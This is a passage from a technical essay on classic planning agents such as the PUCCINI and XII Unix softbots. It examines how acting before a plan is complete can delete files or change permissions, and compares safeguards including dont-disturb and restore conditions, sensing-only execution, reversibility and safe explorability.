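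Such workarounds took effort. When the Washington group wrote knowledge preconditions into the operators, they needed six separate descriptions of `finger`, and even those did not cover everything the command could do. The extra descriptions also gave the planner more options, so the group had to add more rules to guide its search, and these made the system brittle. These difficulties are probably better evidence for Golden's approach than the times are.

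Contingency planners could also represent uncertain effects. Cassandra could execute an action that might have the desired effect and then sense the outcome. But it had no description of the condition that determined the outcome, so it could not plan to check that condition afterwards. Golden thought that C-Buridan might find plans like PUCCINI's by trying every possible sensing action and testing each plan against every possible world, but that the computation required would be "daunting".

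### When the guess changes the world

If `finger map` finds nobody, the softbot loses a little time. A wrong guess can do more damage when the command has causal effects. In another of Golden's examples, the softbot has to compress aips.tex and chooses `compress /papers/*`, which compresses every file in /papers and achieves the goal only if aips.tex is there. Golden uses the example to show how the softbot can make sure of this beforehand, by running `ls` or moving the file into the directory.

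Golden does not discuss what would happen if the softbot compressed first and looked afterwards, so the answer has to be inferred from the published algorithm. PUCCINI leaves the order open whenever an observation supports a secondary precondition. It checks that the verifying effect is an observation, but it has no rule about whether the action that relies on the assumption changes the world. `ls` could therefore come before or after `compress`, with these results:

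| Order | If aips.tex is in /papers | If aips.tex is elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| `ls`, then `compress` | The softbot compresses every file in /papers | The softbot compresses nothing |
| `compress`, then `ls` | The softbot compresses every file in /papers | The softbot compresses every file in /papers and then finds that aips.tex was not among them |

The softbot could do more damage if it searched other directories in the same way. Suppose aips.tex is equally likely to be in any of ten directories, each with 20 files. A softbot that compresses each directory before checking it would compress an average of 5.5 directories, or 110 files, up to and including the right one, while a softbot that checks first would compress only the 20 files in the right directory.

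PUCCINI would still be sound throughout this search in Golden's sense, which is that the agent knows it has achieved the goal by the time it finishes. Each time the softbot compressed the wrong directory, `ls` would show that aips.tex was not there, and PUCCINI would correctly treat the goal as unachieved. Soundness rules out a false report of success, but it does not limit what the softbot changes before it succeeds or gives up, so the other 19 files are unprotected even when aips.tex is in the directory.

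The softbot can decompress files, though it might not know which ones the user had already compressed. Deletion is more serious. Suppose a user wants to print draft.dvi and then delete it. PUCCINI could run `lpr draft.dvi`, then `rm draft.dvi`, then `lpq`. If `lpq` shows that the job never reached the queue, the softbot has deleted the file it needs in order to try again. The ordering rule doesn't prevent this, because `rm` does not need the print job as a precondition. The causal link that protects the file for `lpr` doesn't prevent it either, because `lpr` has already run. A programmer could prevent the mistake by making a confirmed print job a precondition of deleting the file, but this would bring back a knowledge precondition for that one case.

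Golden does not say how often such things happened in the ten test goals, some of which involved compressing files and changing permissions. Golden reports only the goals solved, plans examined, actions executed and time taken. The softbot executed the minimum number of actions needed for each goal, so the test probably included few wrong guesses of this kind.

Golden recognised that some guesses are dangerous. An agent with plenty of time can open a safe by trying every combination, which the physicist Richard Feynman estimated would take four hours. If the safe has an alarm, Golden notes, this is a bad idea, and the agent should find out the combination first. But the published algorithm gives the planner no measure of danger to base that decision on. A verification link works equally well with or without an alarm, because either way the agent learns whether the combination was right as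 soon as it tries the door. A programmer could describe the alarm as an effect of dialling a wrong combination, and the planner would then take it into account if the user had also asked for the alarm to stay silent.

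## Restricting early execution to steps that only gather information

No published rule stopped PUCCINI from compressing a whole directory before checking that the right file was inside. One safeguard would be to delay every action that changes the world until the softbot's plan is complete, and let it run only sensing actions before then.

XII's action language would have made this rule easy to write. It labels every effect "cause" or "observe", so the planner could hold back any step with a causal effect. Under this rule, `ls`, `wc`, `grep` and `pwd` could run early, while `rm`, `mv`, `chmod`, `compress` and `lpr` could not.

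### What the softbot designers did

Golden and colleagues did not state a rule that only sensing actions could run early. They warned that XII might execute other steps just to prepare for a redundant sensing action, which suggests that XII had no such restriction.

Etzioni and colleagues write only that a "special function" chose which steps Rodney executed. That function could have included a rule limiting early execution to sensing steps, but they don't describe one. PUCCINI treats every unexecuted action as a flaw, whatever its effects. Golden's paper doesn't describe a sensing-only rule either, though it refers readers to a 1997 thesis for the details of execution.

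In the /papers example, XII had to run `cd` before it could list the files and plan the printing. Since `cd` changes the shell's current directory, a strict sensing-only rule would have stopped XII unless the shell was already in /papers. XII's tests also included `mv`, which changes the world, but this is weaker evidence that XII made changes before its plan was complete, because it may have run each `mv` only after planning everything else.

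The "find-out" label also does not limit early execution to steps that only gather information. It stops a softbot that is looking for a file named core-dump from giving another file that name, but the softbot may still change a directory's permissions to look inside.

### Listing an unreadable directory

Sensing actions have preconditions, and the softbot may have to change the world to meet them. Suppose a user asks XII to print every file in /archive, a directory the user owns. Its permissions let the softbot enter it but not list its contents, and the shell is currently somewhere else. XII could proceed as follows:

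1. XII adds `ls -a` to get the file names. To meet the preconditions of `ls` that don't yet hold, it also adds `cd /archive` and `chmod u+r /archive`, which gives the owner permission to read the directory.
2. XII can't plan the printing without the file names, so it runs `chmod`, `cd` and `ls -a`.
3. XII plans a print command for each file, runs the commands and reports success.

The user gets the printouts, but the directory's permissions are now different. The request did not mention permissions, so nothing in the plan changes them back.

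A sensing-only rule would stop XII at step 2, and more planning would not help. XII has to run `chmod` before `ls`, but the rule forbids running `chmod` until the plan is complete, and XII can't complete the plan without the file names that `ls` returns.

Better operators would solve part of the problem. The command `ls -a /archive` works from any directory, and the simplified `ls` operator that Golden published for PUCCINI takes the directory as an argument. With such an operator, the softbot would not need `cd`, but it would still need permission to read the directory.

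Etzioni and colleagues suggest that a softbot can assume a file has suitable permissions and replan if the command returns an error. A softbot that did this would try `ls` first and consider `chmod` only if `ls` failed. It would not change the permissions of readable directories, but it would still have to change those of /archive.

The rule could make an exception for any change that a sensing action needs. This would allow `chmod`, but it would also allow much more harmful commands. For example, suppose a softbot has to search a compressed archive and the disk is too full to unpack it. The softbot could delete another file to make room, and the exception would allow it. Since meeting a sensing action's preconditions can take any amount of planning, the exception could cover almost any command.

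The owner may also have made /archive unreadable on purpose. XII's operator defines read permission as a condition to achieve and cannot represent why it is missing.

### Naming what the softbot must not change

Another approach is to list the conditions that need protection, as UWL's "hands-off" label allows, and let the softbot change everything else. The PUCCINI planner enforces a hands-off condition with a causal link from the dummy first step. The link presumably lasts until the end of the plan, so reordering steps can't resolve a threat to it. This protection works on a partial plan because it doesn't depend on which steps the planner has added so far.

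However, a hands-off condition protects only what it describes. If the user protects the existence of every file, a command could still replace the contents of draft.tex, because the file would still exist. The label is also inflexible, since it would stop the softbot from deleting a file even if the user had a backup.

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, proposed two more flexible conditions, called dont-disturb and restore. One of their examples of harm is a softbot that deletes irreplaceable documents without backing them up to meet a target of less than 90% disk use.

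They considered giving the agent a utility function, which ranks states of the world by how good they are, but the agent might then have to examine every plan to find the best one. They also considered making the agent prove each action harmless, but this would take too much computation. Their two conditions can express less than a utility function but are easier to add to an ordinary planner.

### Dont-disturb

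The condition dont-disturb(C) forbids the agent to make C false at any point. C can contain variables, such as f for any file. Let W₀ be the agent's description of the initial state and Wⱼ its description after action j. A sequence of actions satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every action j and every way of filling in C's variables,

if W₀ implies C, then Wⱼ implies C.

Weld and Etzioni use this example:

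dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

Every file must either still exist or have a copy on tape, so the softbot may delete a file once it is backed up.

The agent does not have to fix violations that existed at the start. If C says that nobody else can read a user's files, the agent must not expose any of them, but it can leave a file exposed if it already was. An agent can therefore satisfy any set of dont-disturb conditions by doing nothing, so the conditions can never contradict one another. Checking for contradictions is undecidable for constraints that require the agent to keep something true, so no program can do it correctly in every case.

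Before the planner adds an action, it checks each of the action's effects against each condition. If the planner is considering `rm paper.tex`, it finds that the command would break the example condition unless paper.tex is on tape. It has four possible responses:

- **Disavow** the threat, if the effect was already true at the start. This would apply if paper.tex did not exist.
- **Confront** it, if the action has the harmful effect only in certain circumstances, by making sure that those circumstances don't arise.
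- **Evade** it, by making another part of the condition true. Here the softbot could copy paper.tex to tape first.
- **Refuse** to add the action, and look for another way to achieve the goal.

The softbot can only evade or refuse here, because paper.tex exists and `rm` always deletes it. Dont-disturb also takes priority over the user's request, so the softbot should refuse if it can free enough disk space only by deleting valuable files that it can't back up.

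### Restore

The condition restore(C) lets the agent make C false temporarily, as long as C is true again when the plan ends. For example, restore(compressed(f)) allows a softbot to uncompress old mail files and search them if it compresses them again afterwards. If G is the user's goal and Wₙ is the agent's description of the world after the last action, the plan satisfies restore(C) when, for every way of filling in C's variables,

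if W₀ implies C, then either Wₙ implies C or G implies that C is false.

The last part gives the user's goal priority. If the user asks for an uncompressed copy of a file that was compressed at the start, the softbot doesn't have to compress it again.

Weld and Etzioni planned the cleanup in two phases. The planner first makes a complete plan for the user's goal without considering restore conditions. It then adds a cleanup goal for each condition that plan would leave broken, and plans for those goals too. Cleanup actions can also break restore conditions, as when someone wipes crumbs from a countertop onto a clean floor, so the planner checks those actions as well. If it can't find a plan for a cleanup goal, it drops that goal and moves on to the next.

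### What the proposal assumed

Weld and Etzioni assumed that the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has a predictable result. They ended by asking how to relax the assumptions of complete information and a static world.

The cleanup method also requires a finished plan, whereas the planner makes the dont-disturb check each time it adds an action. In their other 1994 paper, on the Internet softbot, Etzioni and Weld called these ideas preliminary and "as yet unimplemented".

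Incomplete information weakens dont-disturb. Suppose a softbot runs `rm *` in a directory it has never listed. The definition protects a file only if W₀ implies that the file exists or is on tape. W₀ implies neither for files the softbot has never seen, so the command could delete them without violating dont-disturb.

A stricter planner could refuse any action it did not know to be harmless. The softbot would then have to list the directory and check that every file was on tape before running `rm *`. This is safer, but it requires more sensing, and those sensing actions have preconditions too.

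### Why restore is weak on a partial plan

If Weld and Etzioni's planner already had a list of the files in /archive, it could plan all the printing, find that `chmod` breaks a restore condition, and add a command to remove the read permission afterwards, all before the softbot ran anything. XII has to run `chmod` to get the file names, so it would change the permissions before planning any cleanup.

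The softbot might then never clean up. If the printer is broken and XII stops without completing a plan, the second phase never starts and the directory stays readable. Even if the printing succeeds, the plan may contain no record of the change. Rodney, for example, removed each step from the plan after executing it, so a cleanup method that checked only the remaining steps would miss `chmod`.

Early execution also removes a possible repair. Weld and Etzioni note that the planner might choose an action that makes a mess it can't clean up, when another action would have achieved the goal without one. They suggest that the planner could go back and choose the other action, though this could require an exhaustive search. Going back would not help if the softbot had already run the first action.

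They expected cleanup to be easy in most software because most commands have an inverse, and they report no such problems in the cases they investigated. They had not yet implemented the ideas, so they probably worked through those cases on paper.

The softbot also needs to know the original permissions so that it can restore them. Unless it starts with complete information, it has to check them before changing them. On Unix it could run `ls -ld /archive`, which shows the directory's permissions without listing its contents.

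PUCCINI's goal language could express this as what Golden calls a "tidiness" goal. Such a goal combines the "initially" and "satisfy" labels, so the softbot has to learn a condition's original value and make sure the condition has that value at the end. The planner has this goal from the start, so it can't report success until the softbot has restored the permissions.

A tidiness goal still doesn't guarantee cleanup if the softbot gives up partway through. To reduce this risk, the softbot could find the command that undoes a change before making the change, and run it even if the rest of the plan fails.

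Restoring a condition also does not undo what happened in the meantime. If the softbot makes /archive readable by everyone, another user could copy the list of files before the softbot changes the permissions back. A dont-disturb condition on the directory's privacy would prevent this by forbidding the change, but then the softbot might not be able to list the files.

### Comparing three policies

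The table shows which steps a softbot could run while its plan is still partial under three policies. The restorable-changes policy allows sensing and any change the softbot can later reverse.

| Step on a partial plan | No restriction | Sensing only | Sensing and restorable changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the current directory, if it is readable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Use `cd` to reach another directory and list it | Yes | No | Yes |
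| Use `chmod` to make a directory readable | Yes | No | Yes, if the softbot knows the original permissions |
| Uncompress an old mail file to search it | Yes | No | Yes, if it can compress the file again |
| Email a colleague to ask where a file is | Yes | No | No, because it can't recall the message |
| Delete draft.tex before finding the "theorem" file | Yes | No | Only if it has a backup it can restore |

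With no restriction on early execution, the softbot can reach any goal for which it has suitable commands, unless an early action makes the goal impossible. For example, it could delete draft.tex and then find that the user wanted to print that file.

Under the sensing-only policy, the softbot can print the files in a readable directory if the shell is already there. It can also carry out the "theorem" request safely if it can run `grep` without any preparation. The main risk is that the softbot gets stuck, as it does with /archive. The policy can also block a harmless change because the planner still needs information for an unrelated part of the plan.

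Allowing restorable changes lets the softbot print the files in /archive and search compressed mail. But the softbot may leave changes behind or cause harm before it can reverse them. The policy also depends on the softbot correctly judging what it can restore. `chmod` is easy to reverse if the softbot knows the old permissions, but moving a file may overwrite another file whose contents it can't recover.

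The policies can be combined with explicit conditions. For example, a softbot could generally make restorable changes but treat permissions as hands-off. It would then search the compressed mail but ask the user for help with /archive.

### Reading can have side effects

The sensing-only policy assumes that reading has no effects outside the softbot, but a step that only reads can still be premature, because Unix can record when someone last read a file. Suppose a user wants to find which log files contain the word "error" and then delete every log that nobody has read for a month. If the softbot runs `grep` first and the file system updates access times on every read, all the logs will appear to have been read that day, and the softbot will find nothing to delete.

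A planner could avoid this by checking the access times before running `grep`, but only if the operator for `grep` includes the change in access time. A strict sensing-only rule will block `grep` on a partial plan if the programmer lists that change as a causal effect. If the programmer leaves it out, the rule will allow `grep`, but the planner won't detect the conflict. The accuracy of the rule is therefore limited by the accuracy of the command descriptions.

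Reading from other computers also uses their resources. To watch for events, Rodney's goal manager periodically had the planner check each item on its list. A single check may be trivial, but many softbots checking the same bulletin board could slow it down. Some databases charge for searches, so a softbot could spend a user's money without changing a file.

One of Etzioni and Weld's aims for softbot safety was that a softbot should be "thrifty", meaning that it should limit its use of valuable resources. Weld and Etzioni suggested marking such resources with a min-consume constraint, which would require the agent to use as little of them as possible. They left this as an open problem because the agent might have to examine every plan to find the one that used the least.

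A query can also disclose information. When the softbot runs `finger mitchell@cmu.edu`, it sends the name to a computer at Carnegie Mellon, whose operator could record the request. This hardly matters for most names, but it matters more if the softbot searches an outside database for the title of a confidential memo, because the softbot can't undo the disclosure. XII's "observe" label covers only what the softbot learns, so a programmer would have to describe what other people learn as a causal effect.

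### Is an imperfect restriction still useful?

Despite these gaps, the sensing-only rule still prevents the softbot from deleting, moving or overwriting a file until its plan is complete. By then the planner has considered all the goals the user has given it and can detect conflicts between them.

The sensing-only rule is also easier to apply than Sense Before Closing or a set of hands-off and dont-disturb conditions, which require someone to say in advance what is dangerous or what needs protecting. It needs only accurate descriptions of what each command changes, which a programmer can write once and reuse for every task.

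Most of the side effects that the rule does not cover are also less serious than losing the only copy of a file. Changing an access time or adding a small load to a server usually does little harm. The main exception is disclosure, which can be serious and permanent, so a softbot that handles confidential information would need a separate limit on what it sends to other computers.

The rule stops the softbot from completing some reasonable requests. None of the Washington group's papers discussed here measured how often this would happen. Allowing `cd` in a shell that only the softbot uses would remove one common obstacle with little risk. For changes such as `chmod`, the softbot could stop and ask the user, who may know why the directory is unreadable.

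## Reversible and irreversible actions: when acting early cannot lose the goal

Golden and colleagues could not say whether XII was complete, meaning it would find a plan whenever one existed. They considered completeness "ill-defined" for a planner that executes actions during its search, because an irreversible command such as `rm` can make an achievable goal impossible.

Their example is Frank Stockton's story "The Lady, or the Tiger?", in which a man has to open one of two doors. He wins if the lady is behind it and dies if the tiger is, and he can't find out which without opening one. A winning plan exists, namely opening the lady's door, so by the usual definition a complete planner must produce a plan that is guaranteed to win, which is impossible.

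### Why the usual definition fails

Suppose the lady is behind the left door in one version of the story and behind the right door in another. The man has the same information in both, so a deterministic planner will open the same door in both, and in one version he dies. Choosing at random gives him only an even chance in each version. More computing time doesn't help, because computation can't reveal what is behind the doors. *Online Search*, a set of course questions by Weinman, quotes a textbook's general form of this argument: "no algorithm can avoid dead ends in all state spaces". A dead end is a state from which the agent can no longer reach the goal.

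A more reasonable standard takes account of what the agent knows. *Planning with Incomplete Information as Heuristic Search in Belief Space* (Bonet and Geffner, 2000) uses the term belief state for the set of states the agent considers possible. The agent may take an action only if it is applicable in every one of those states, and it has reached the goal only when all the remaining states are goal states. Under this standard, a complete planner must find a plan that works in every possible state, if there is one. No such plan exists for the man facing the doors, so a planner that fails to find one is not at fault.

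Running `rm` too early can lose a goal that a safe plan would have achieved. For example, a softbot may have to print the file that contains the word "theorem" and delete draft.tex. If it finds the file with `grep` and prints it before deleting draft.tex, it achieves both goals whichever file contains the word. If it deletes draft.tex first and the word was in that file, it can no longer print the file.

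Even when an action can be reversed, *Agent-Centered Search* points out, the agent may not have learned how to undo it.

### Safely explorable worlds

In some worlds an agent can't make this kind of mistake. Koenig and Simmons (1998), in *Solving Robot Navigation Problems with Initial Pose Uncertainty Using Real-Time Heuristic Search*, call them safely explorable. Their definition uses the number of actions an agent needs to reach the goal from a state s when every uncertain outcome goes against it:

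gd(s) = 0 if s is a goal state, and otherwise

gd(s) = 1 + minₐ maxₛ′ gd(s′),

where a ranges over the available actions and s′ over the states that a might lead to. The agent picks the best action and an imaginary opponent picks the worst outcome. If the opponent can keep the agent from the goal for ever, the distance is infinite.

A world is safely explorable if this distance is finite for every state the agent could get into before reaching a goal. A finite distance from the starting state is not enough. In the "theorem" example, the distance at the start is 3 (`grep`, the print command and `rm`). If the agent runs `rm` too early, the distance becomes infinite, because in the worst case the word was in draft.tex.

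Koenig and Simmons studied robots that had a map of a maze but didn't know where in it they were. They required that a robot could get from any position and orientation to any other, and that the maze was asymmetrical enough for the robot to work out its position. A robot in such a maze might waste time in the wrong corridor, but it could always come back.

If the goal is reachable at the start, every action is reversible, and only the agent changes the world, then the world is safely explorable, because the agent can always return to where it began. A world can also be safely explorable when some actions are irreversible. Deleting a scratch file, for example, can't be undone, but it doesn't affect a goal that doesn't involve the file. Safe explorability therefore depends on the goal and does not rule out other harm. If a user asks only for a word count, a softbot could delete all of the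 user's photographs and the world would still be safely explorable.

### Real-time search and the missing way back

Richard Korf's LRTA* (Learning Real-Time A*), published in 1990, shows what an agent can achieve in a safely explorable world with very little planning. It keeps an estimate of the distance to the goal from each state. In its simplest form, with every action costing 1, it repeats three steps:

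1. For each neighbouring state, add 1 to that state's estimate.
2. Replace the current state's estimate with the lowest of these totals.
3. Move to the neighbour that gave the lowest total.

Lecture slides from the University of Toronto list the conditions under which RTA*, a closely related algorithm by Korf, will reach the goal. The number of states must be finite, every action must have a positive cost, the initial estimates must be finite, and the goal must be reachable from every state. LRTA* will reach the goal under the same conditions.

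The reason is that an agent can't circle forever without raising its estimates. Suppose it keeps revisiting the same group of states. Each time it moves from the state with the lowest estimate in the group to another state in the group, the estimate of the state it left rises by at least 1, so the group's estimates keep growing. Since the goal is reachable, some action leads out of the group, and eventually that action looks better than staying.

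LRTA* also improves over repeated trials. If its initial estimates are never too high and it keeps its learned estimates between trials, its route from a given start eventually becomes as short as possible.

A graph with five states shows both results. The agent starts at S and can go to D or B. From B it can go to C, and from C to the goal, G. From D it can only return to S. The initial estimates are S = 2, D = 1, B = 2, C = 1 and G = 0.

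| Agent is at | Totals for its options | New estimate | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | D: 2, B: 3 | S = 2 | To D |
| D | S: 3 | D = 3 | To S |
| S | D: 4, B: 3 | S = 3 | To B |
| B | C: 2 | B = 2 | To C |
| C | G: 1 | C = 1 | To G |

The agent takes five moves, two of them wasted on D. On a second trial, it compares a total of 4 for D with 3 for B, goes straight to B and finishes in three moves.

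If there is no way back from D to S, the first row of the table stays the same, so the agent still moves to D and gets stuck there. It can learn that the move was a mistake only after making it. An agent that looked two moves ahead would see that D leads nowhere, but it would have to look further ahead to detect a more distant dead end.

In *Avoiding Dead Ends in Real-Time Heuristic Search*, Cserna, Doyle and colleagues (2018) tested a more powerful version of LRTA* in two simulated worlds with dead ends. In one, an agent crossed a grid of moving obstacles. In the other, a vehicle that could change its speed only gradually drove around a track. Collisions became less common as the agent got more time to plan, but they still happened when it could examine 1,000 states during an action. The track was particularly difficult because the estimates led the agent towards states close to the finish,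 where the vehicle was likely to be going too fast to stop.

Their remedy is to have the user identify certain states as safe, such as standing in a bunker or being at rest. The agent then prefers actions after which it already knows a way to a safe state. They prove that the agent will always have such a way out if three conditions hold:

- The agent knows a way to a safe state at the start.
- From every state with a known way to safety, another such state is at most k steps away.
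- The agent has time to search everything within k steps before it acts.

Keeping an escape route to a safe state is much like driving no faster than the visible road allows. However, the agent may stay safe without ever reaching the goal. Checking for safe states only when the search happened to come across them was better than not checking, but it did not protect the agent reliably. The SafeRTS algorithm therefore spends part of its planning time looking for an escape route from whichever option seems most promising. Cserna, Gall and Ruml (2019) later redesigned this approach in *Improved Safe Real-time Heuristic Search*.

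For a softbot, a safe state might be one in which every original file still exists or has a backup. But the 2018 guarantee assumes that the agent can observe the whole state and predict the result of every action, and a softbot can do neither in a directory whose contents it hasn't listed.

### When more information justifies stopping the search

The agents in those tests stopped planning because they ran out of time. Genesereth and Nourbakhsh looked for conditions that guarantee a planner can stop early without overlooking an important alternative. Their rules all come from the idea that, if reaching the goal is all that matters, a planner can ignore a branch when another branch has equal or greater information.

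The planner can compare branches precisely by their belief states. Suppose one branch leads to the belief state b₁ and another to b₂, and every state in b₁ is also in b₂. Any plan that works from all the states in b₂ also works from all the states in b₁, so the planner can drop the branch that leads to b₂.

For example, suppose a softbot has to print aips.tex, which is in /a, /b or /c. If it runs `ls /a`, it will either find the file or narrow the possibilities to /b and /c. Either result only rules out possibilities, so any plan that would have worked before the listing will still work after it. The planner can therefore run the command before the plan is complete.

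This argument also supports the sensing-only rule for early execution. An action that only provides information can rule out possible states but can't add new ones, so it can't destroy an existing plan. A reversible action also preserves existing plans, as long as the undo works in every state the softbot considers possible. No command can undo `rm`, so it doesn't qualify. After `cd /papers`, the shell is in a new directory, so the new belief state is not a subset of the old one. But the softbot can return to the old directory and follow any plan it had before, using two extra commands.

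The comparison depends on which states remain possible, not just how many. The man who opens the wrong door goes from two possible states to one, so he has complete information about his situation. But he is now facing a tiger, a state that was not one of the original two.

The condition that only the goal matters is also strong. A planner following the rule ignores the cost of reaching the goal, so it could run a $50 search to save a moment's planning. It also ignores opportunities that disappear while it is looking. If a train leaves in six minutes, checking the timetable changes the time as well as what the traveller knows, and a plan that worked before the check may fail after it. The comparison can detect this only if the state includes the time.

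### Acting on assumptions without losing the goal

Nourbakhsh and Genesereth went on to build robots that acted on guesses. *Assumptive Planning and Execution* (1996) sets two requirements for such a robot. It must not believe it has solved a problem when it hasn't, and it must not take steps that make the problem unsolvable. The paper presents an algorithm that keeps the goal reachable and gives conditions under which the approach is sound and complete.

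PUCCINI met the first requirement by always checking its assumptions before reporting success, but its published algorithm had no rule for the second. A planner could meet both by using its guess to choose the next step and then testing that step against every state it still considers possible. If the step would make the goal unreachable in any of those states, the agent should gather more information before taking it.

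Nourbakhsh, Powers and Birchfield's robot Dervish won the 1994 AAAI National Robot Competition. Their 1995 paper, *DERVISH An Office-Navigating Robot*, explains that the robot kept a list of every position it might be in and planned as though it were in the most likely one. It updated the list as it moved, and made a new plan when the most likely position was no longer on its route. A wrong guess in an office building usually meant a detour, which is much less harmful than what a wrong guess can do in a file system. Nourbakhsh developed a formal account of this work in a 1997 book, *Interleaving Planning and Execution for Autonomous Robots*.

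A stricter option is to keep irreversible actions away from the part of the system that acts quickly. *A Reactive Planner for a Model-Based Executive* (Williams and Nayak, 1997) describes Burton, a spacecraft control planner that generates irreversible, potentially damaging sequences only to make repairs. Firing a pyro valve, for example, permanently cuts off part of the propulsion system. Williams and Nayak leave such decisions to a slower planner or to human operators.

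### Which Unix commands can a softbot undo?

A softbot could follow a similar policy if it knew which of its commands were reversible. Whether a command is reversible often depends on what the softbot recorded beforehand.

| Command | Can the softbot undo it? | What it needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| `cd` | Yes, by changing back | The name of the original directory |
| `mv` | Yes, if it did not overwrite another file | The original path, and a copy of any file already at the destination |
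| `chmod` | Yes | The original permissions of every file affected |
| `compress` | Yes, with `uncompress` | A list of the files that were already compressed |
| `rm` | Only from a copy | A copy of the file |
| Sending mail | No | Nothing would be enough |

The records matter most when one command affects many files. For example, `chmod g+r *` gives the group permission to read the files in a directory. Running `chmod g-r *` afterwards may not reverse the change exactly, because it also removes read permission from any files the group could already read. To undo the first command correctly, the softbot needs a list of the permissions from before it ran.

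Even with records, undoing changes in the wrong order can cause harm. Suppose a softbot renames draft.tex to old.tex and then renames new.tex to draft.tex. If it then reverses the first step by moving old.tex back to draft.tex, it overwrites the text that came from new.tex, so it has to reverse the second step first.

A reversible action can also become irreversible. A softbot that compresses a large directory can normally uncompress it later, but not if other files have since filled the disk. An operator description that simply marks `compress` as reversible would omit this condition.

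A copy makes `rm` reversible only if it is made first, so a planner must plan and run the copying command before it runs `rm` early.

### Is it worth looking first?

When an action is irreversible, the planner can compare the cost of checking with the expected cost of a mistake. Suppose that looking at a file before deleting it costs 1 unit, a wrong deletion costs 500, and there is a 0.01 chance that the deletion is wrong. If the softbot deletes the file without looking, the expected loss is

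0.01 × 500 = 5.

Looking costs 1, so it is worth it, provided that it reliably reveals the mistake. In general, if looking costs c, a mistake costs L and the chance of a mistake is p, the softbot should look when

p × L > c.

With these costs, looking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake is above 1/500, or 0.2%. If the check catches only some mistakes, the expected saving shrinks in proportion, so here the check must catch more than a fifth of them to be worthwhile. If the softbot had to pay 10 units to consult an outside database, looking would cost more than it saved.

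The softbot could also copy the file first. If copying costs 1 and restoring the file costs 2, the expected cost is 1 + 0.01 × 2 = 1.02, almost the same as looking. Copying would be better if the softbot had no reliable way to check, but it helps only if someone notices the mistake before the copy is gone.

Small risks also add up. If a softbot deletes 100 files without checking them, and each deletion independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, it has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake. Its expected loss is 500. One `grep` command could check all 100 files, so checking first is much more worthwhile than it is for a single file.

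Estimating p is the difficult part. A softbot might learn how often files with a certain name turn out to be important, but it is much harder to estimate the chance that a goal it hasn't yet examined will need draft.tex. Golden and colleagues called decision theory an elegant framework for calculating the value of information, but in XII they gave up that elegance for a complete implementation that could tackle practical problems.

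### Simulating an action before committing to it

An agent can also estimate the consequences of an action by simulating it many times. Lima, Vinci and colleagues tested this on a robot that collected objects from two tables and took them to a third, in *Acting and Planning with Hierarchical Operational Models on a Mobile Robot* (2025). Their acting engine, RAE, has several methods for each task, written as ordinary programs. Before RAE chooses one, a planner called UPOM simulates the available methods from the current state and recommends the one with the highest expected utility. RAE starts executing that method and consults UPOM again when it reaches another subtask.

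Each robot command has a simulated version, and human experts supplied its costs and probabilities of success. UPOM ran 100 simulations for each subtask, which took about a second. In one trial, the robot used a box to carry several objects at once, although the box had no value in the utility function. The robot collected all four objects in 500 seconds, compared with 549 in a trial without the box.

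In two of the six trials that Lima and colleagues report, the robot collected every object. In another, it failed three times to reach a table, went to a different one, and later returned to the first table successfully. It could recover because the failed drives left the objects where they were. In the remaining trials it missed objects, sometimes because its camera had not detected them. Simulation could not help in those cases because UPOM had no record of the undetected objects.

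UPOM was also least useful when the robot had the least information. The utility function gives no reward for exploring, and the simulations at the start of each trial ended before the robot had collected anything, so they all counted as failures. When that happens, RAE falls back on a method it hasn't tried yet. This is a serious weakness in an agent that acts to learn, and it would matter more if some of the untried methods were irreversible.

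Rare disasters are another problem for simulation. If an action has a 1% chance of ending in disaster, 100 independent simulations of it will all miss the disaster about 37% of the time. UPOM divides its simulations among several methods, so it may try a particular action far fewer than 100 times. Even when a disaster appears, its effect on the average depends on how large a loss the utility function assigns to it. Lima and colleagues did not test the robot in dead ends, which are situations it could not recover from, and they list these as future work.

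## Web query agents: reading early and executing on a guess

A softbot that runs `rm` too early can permanently delete a file, but a program that only looks things up usually wastes only time if it acts too early. In the mid-1990s, Craig Knoblock's group at the University of Southern California built agents that mostly looked things up, answering questions by combining data from databases and other agents on a network. *Planning, executing, sensing, and replanning for information gathering* (Knoblock, 1995) presented the agents' planner, Sage.

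### Sage: planning one query while another runs

Knoblock and Ambite (1995), in *Agents for Information Gathering*, explain the planning method with an example in which a user asks which types of ship with a range of over 10,000 miles can use which seaports. A ship fits if its draft, the depth of its hull below the water, is less than the depth of the port's channel. One agent has the data on ships and another has the data on ports and channels. The planner retrieves both sets of data, moves them to the agent that received the question and compares the drafts with the channel depths there.

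Like XII, this planner extends UCPOP and treats a plan as unfinished until every action has run. But it can often plan every step before running any, because one retrieval step covers a set of records of any size. It looks for the plan it estimates to be most efficient, and it delays execution as long as possible because running an action commits it to the plan containing that action. After that, it considers only ways to extend or repair that plan. Reading early doesn't change the data, but it can commit the planner to a slow way of retrieving the rest.

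Interleaving becomes useful once queries are running:

- **Parallel execution.** The planner starts a separate process for each action, so it can query both agents at once and carry on planning while it waits.
- **New questions.** When another question arrives, the planner adds it to the current plan as an open goal. It plans for that goal before starting any more actions.
- **Failed sources.** If a source fails, the planner removes the failed part of the plan and replans it while the other queries continue. In the shipping example, two agents have data on seaports, so one can replace the other for a simple list of ports. Only one of them has the channel depths, so the planner could not replace it for the full question.

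The planner can also use sensing to choose between sources. Ashish, Knoblock and Levy (1997), in *Information gathering plans with sensing actions*, argue that when many sources might be relevant, a planner may not be able to choose among them efficiently before execution. Suppose the records for one ship could be in any of 20 fleet databases, and a directory lists which fleet each ship belongs to. An agent that checks the directory first needs two requests instead of up to 20, though it would save nothing if there were only two databases.

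Knoblock and Ambite's account of interleaving gives no timings to show how much time these features saved. The agents could also insert, update and delete data, and the execution rules make no exception for those operations. An early deletion could therefore cause the same trouble as it does for a softbot.

### Running a step before its input arrives

Running queries in parallel helps only when neither query needs the other's answer. TheaterLoc, an agent that mapped restaurants and theatres in US cities, took about seven seconds per request, roughly 90% of it waiting for websites. Barish and Knoblock's 2002 paper, *Speculative Execution for Information Gathering Plans*, proposed using this waiting time for speculative execution, a technique from computer processors. The program predicts the answer to a slow query and runs later steps on that prediction. When the real answer arrives, it keeps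 those results only if the prediction was right.

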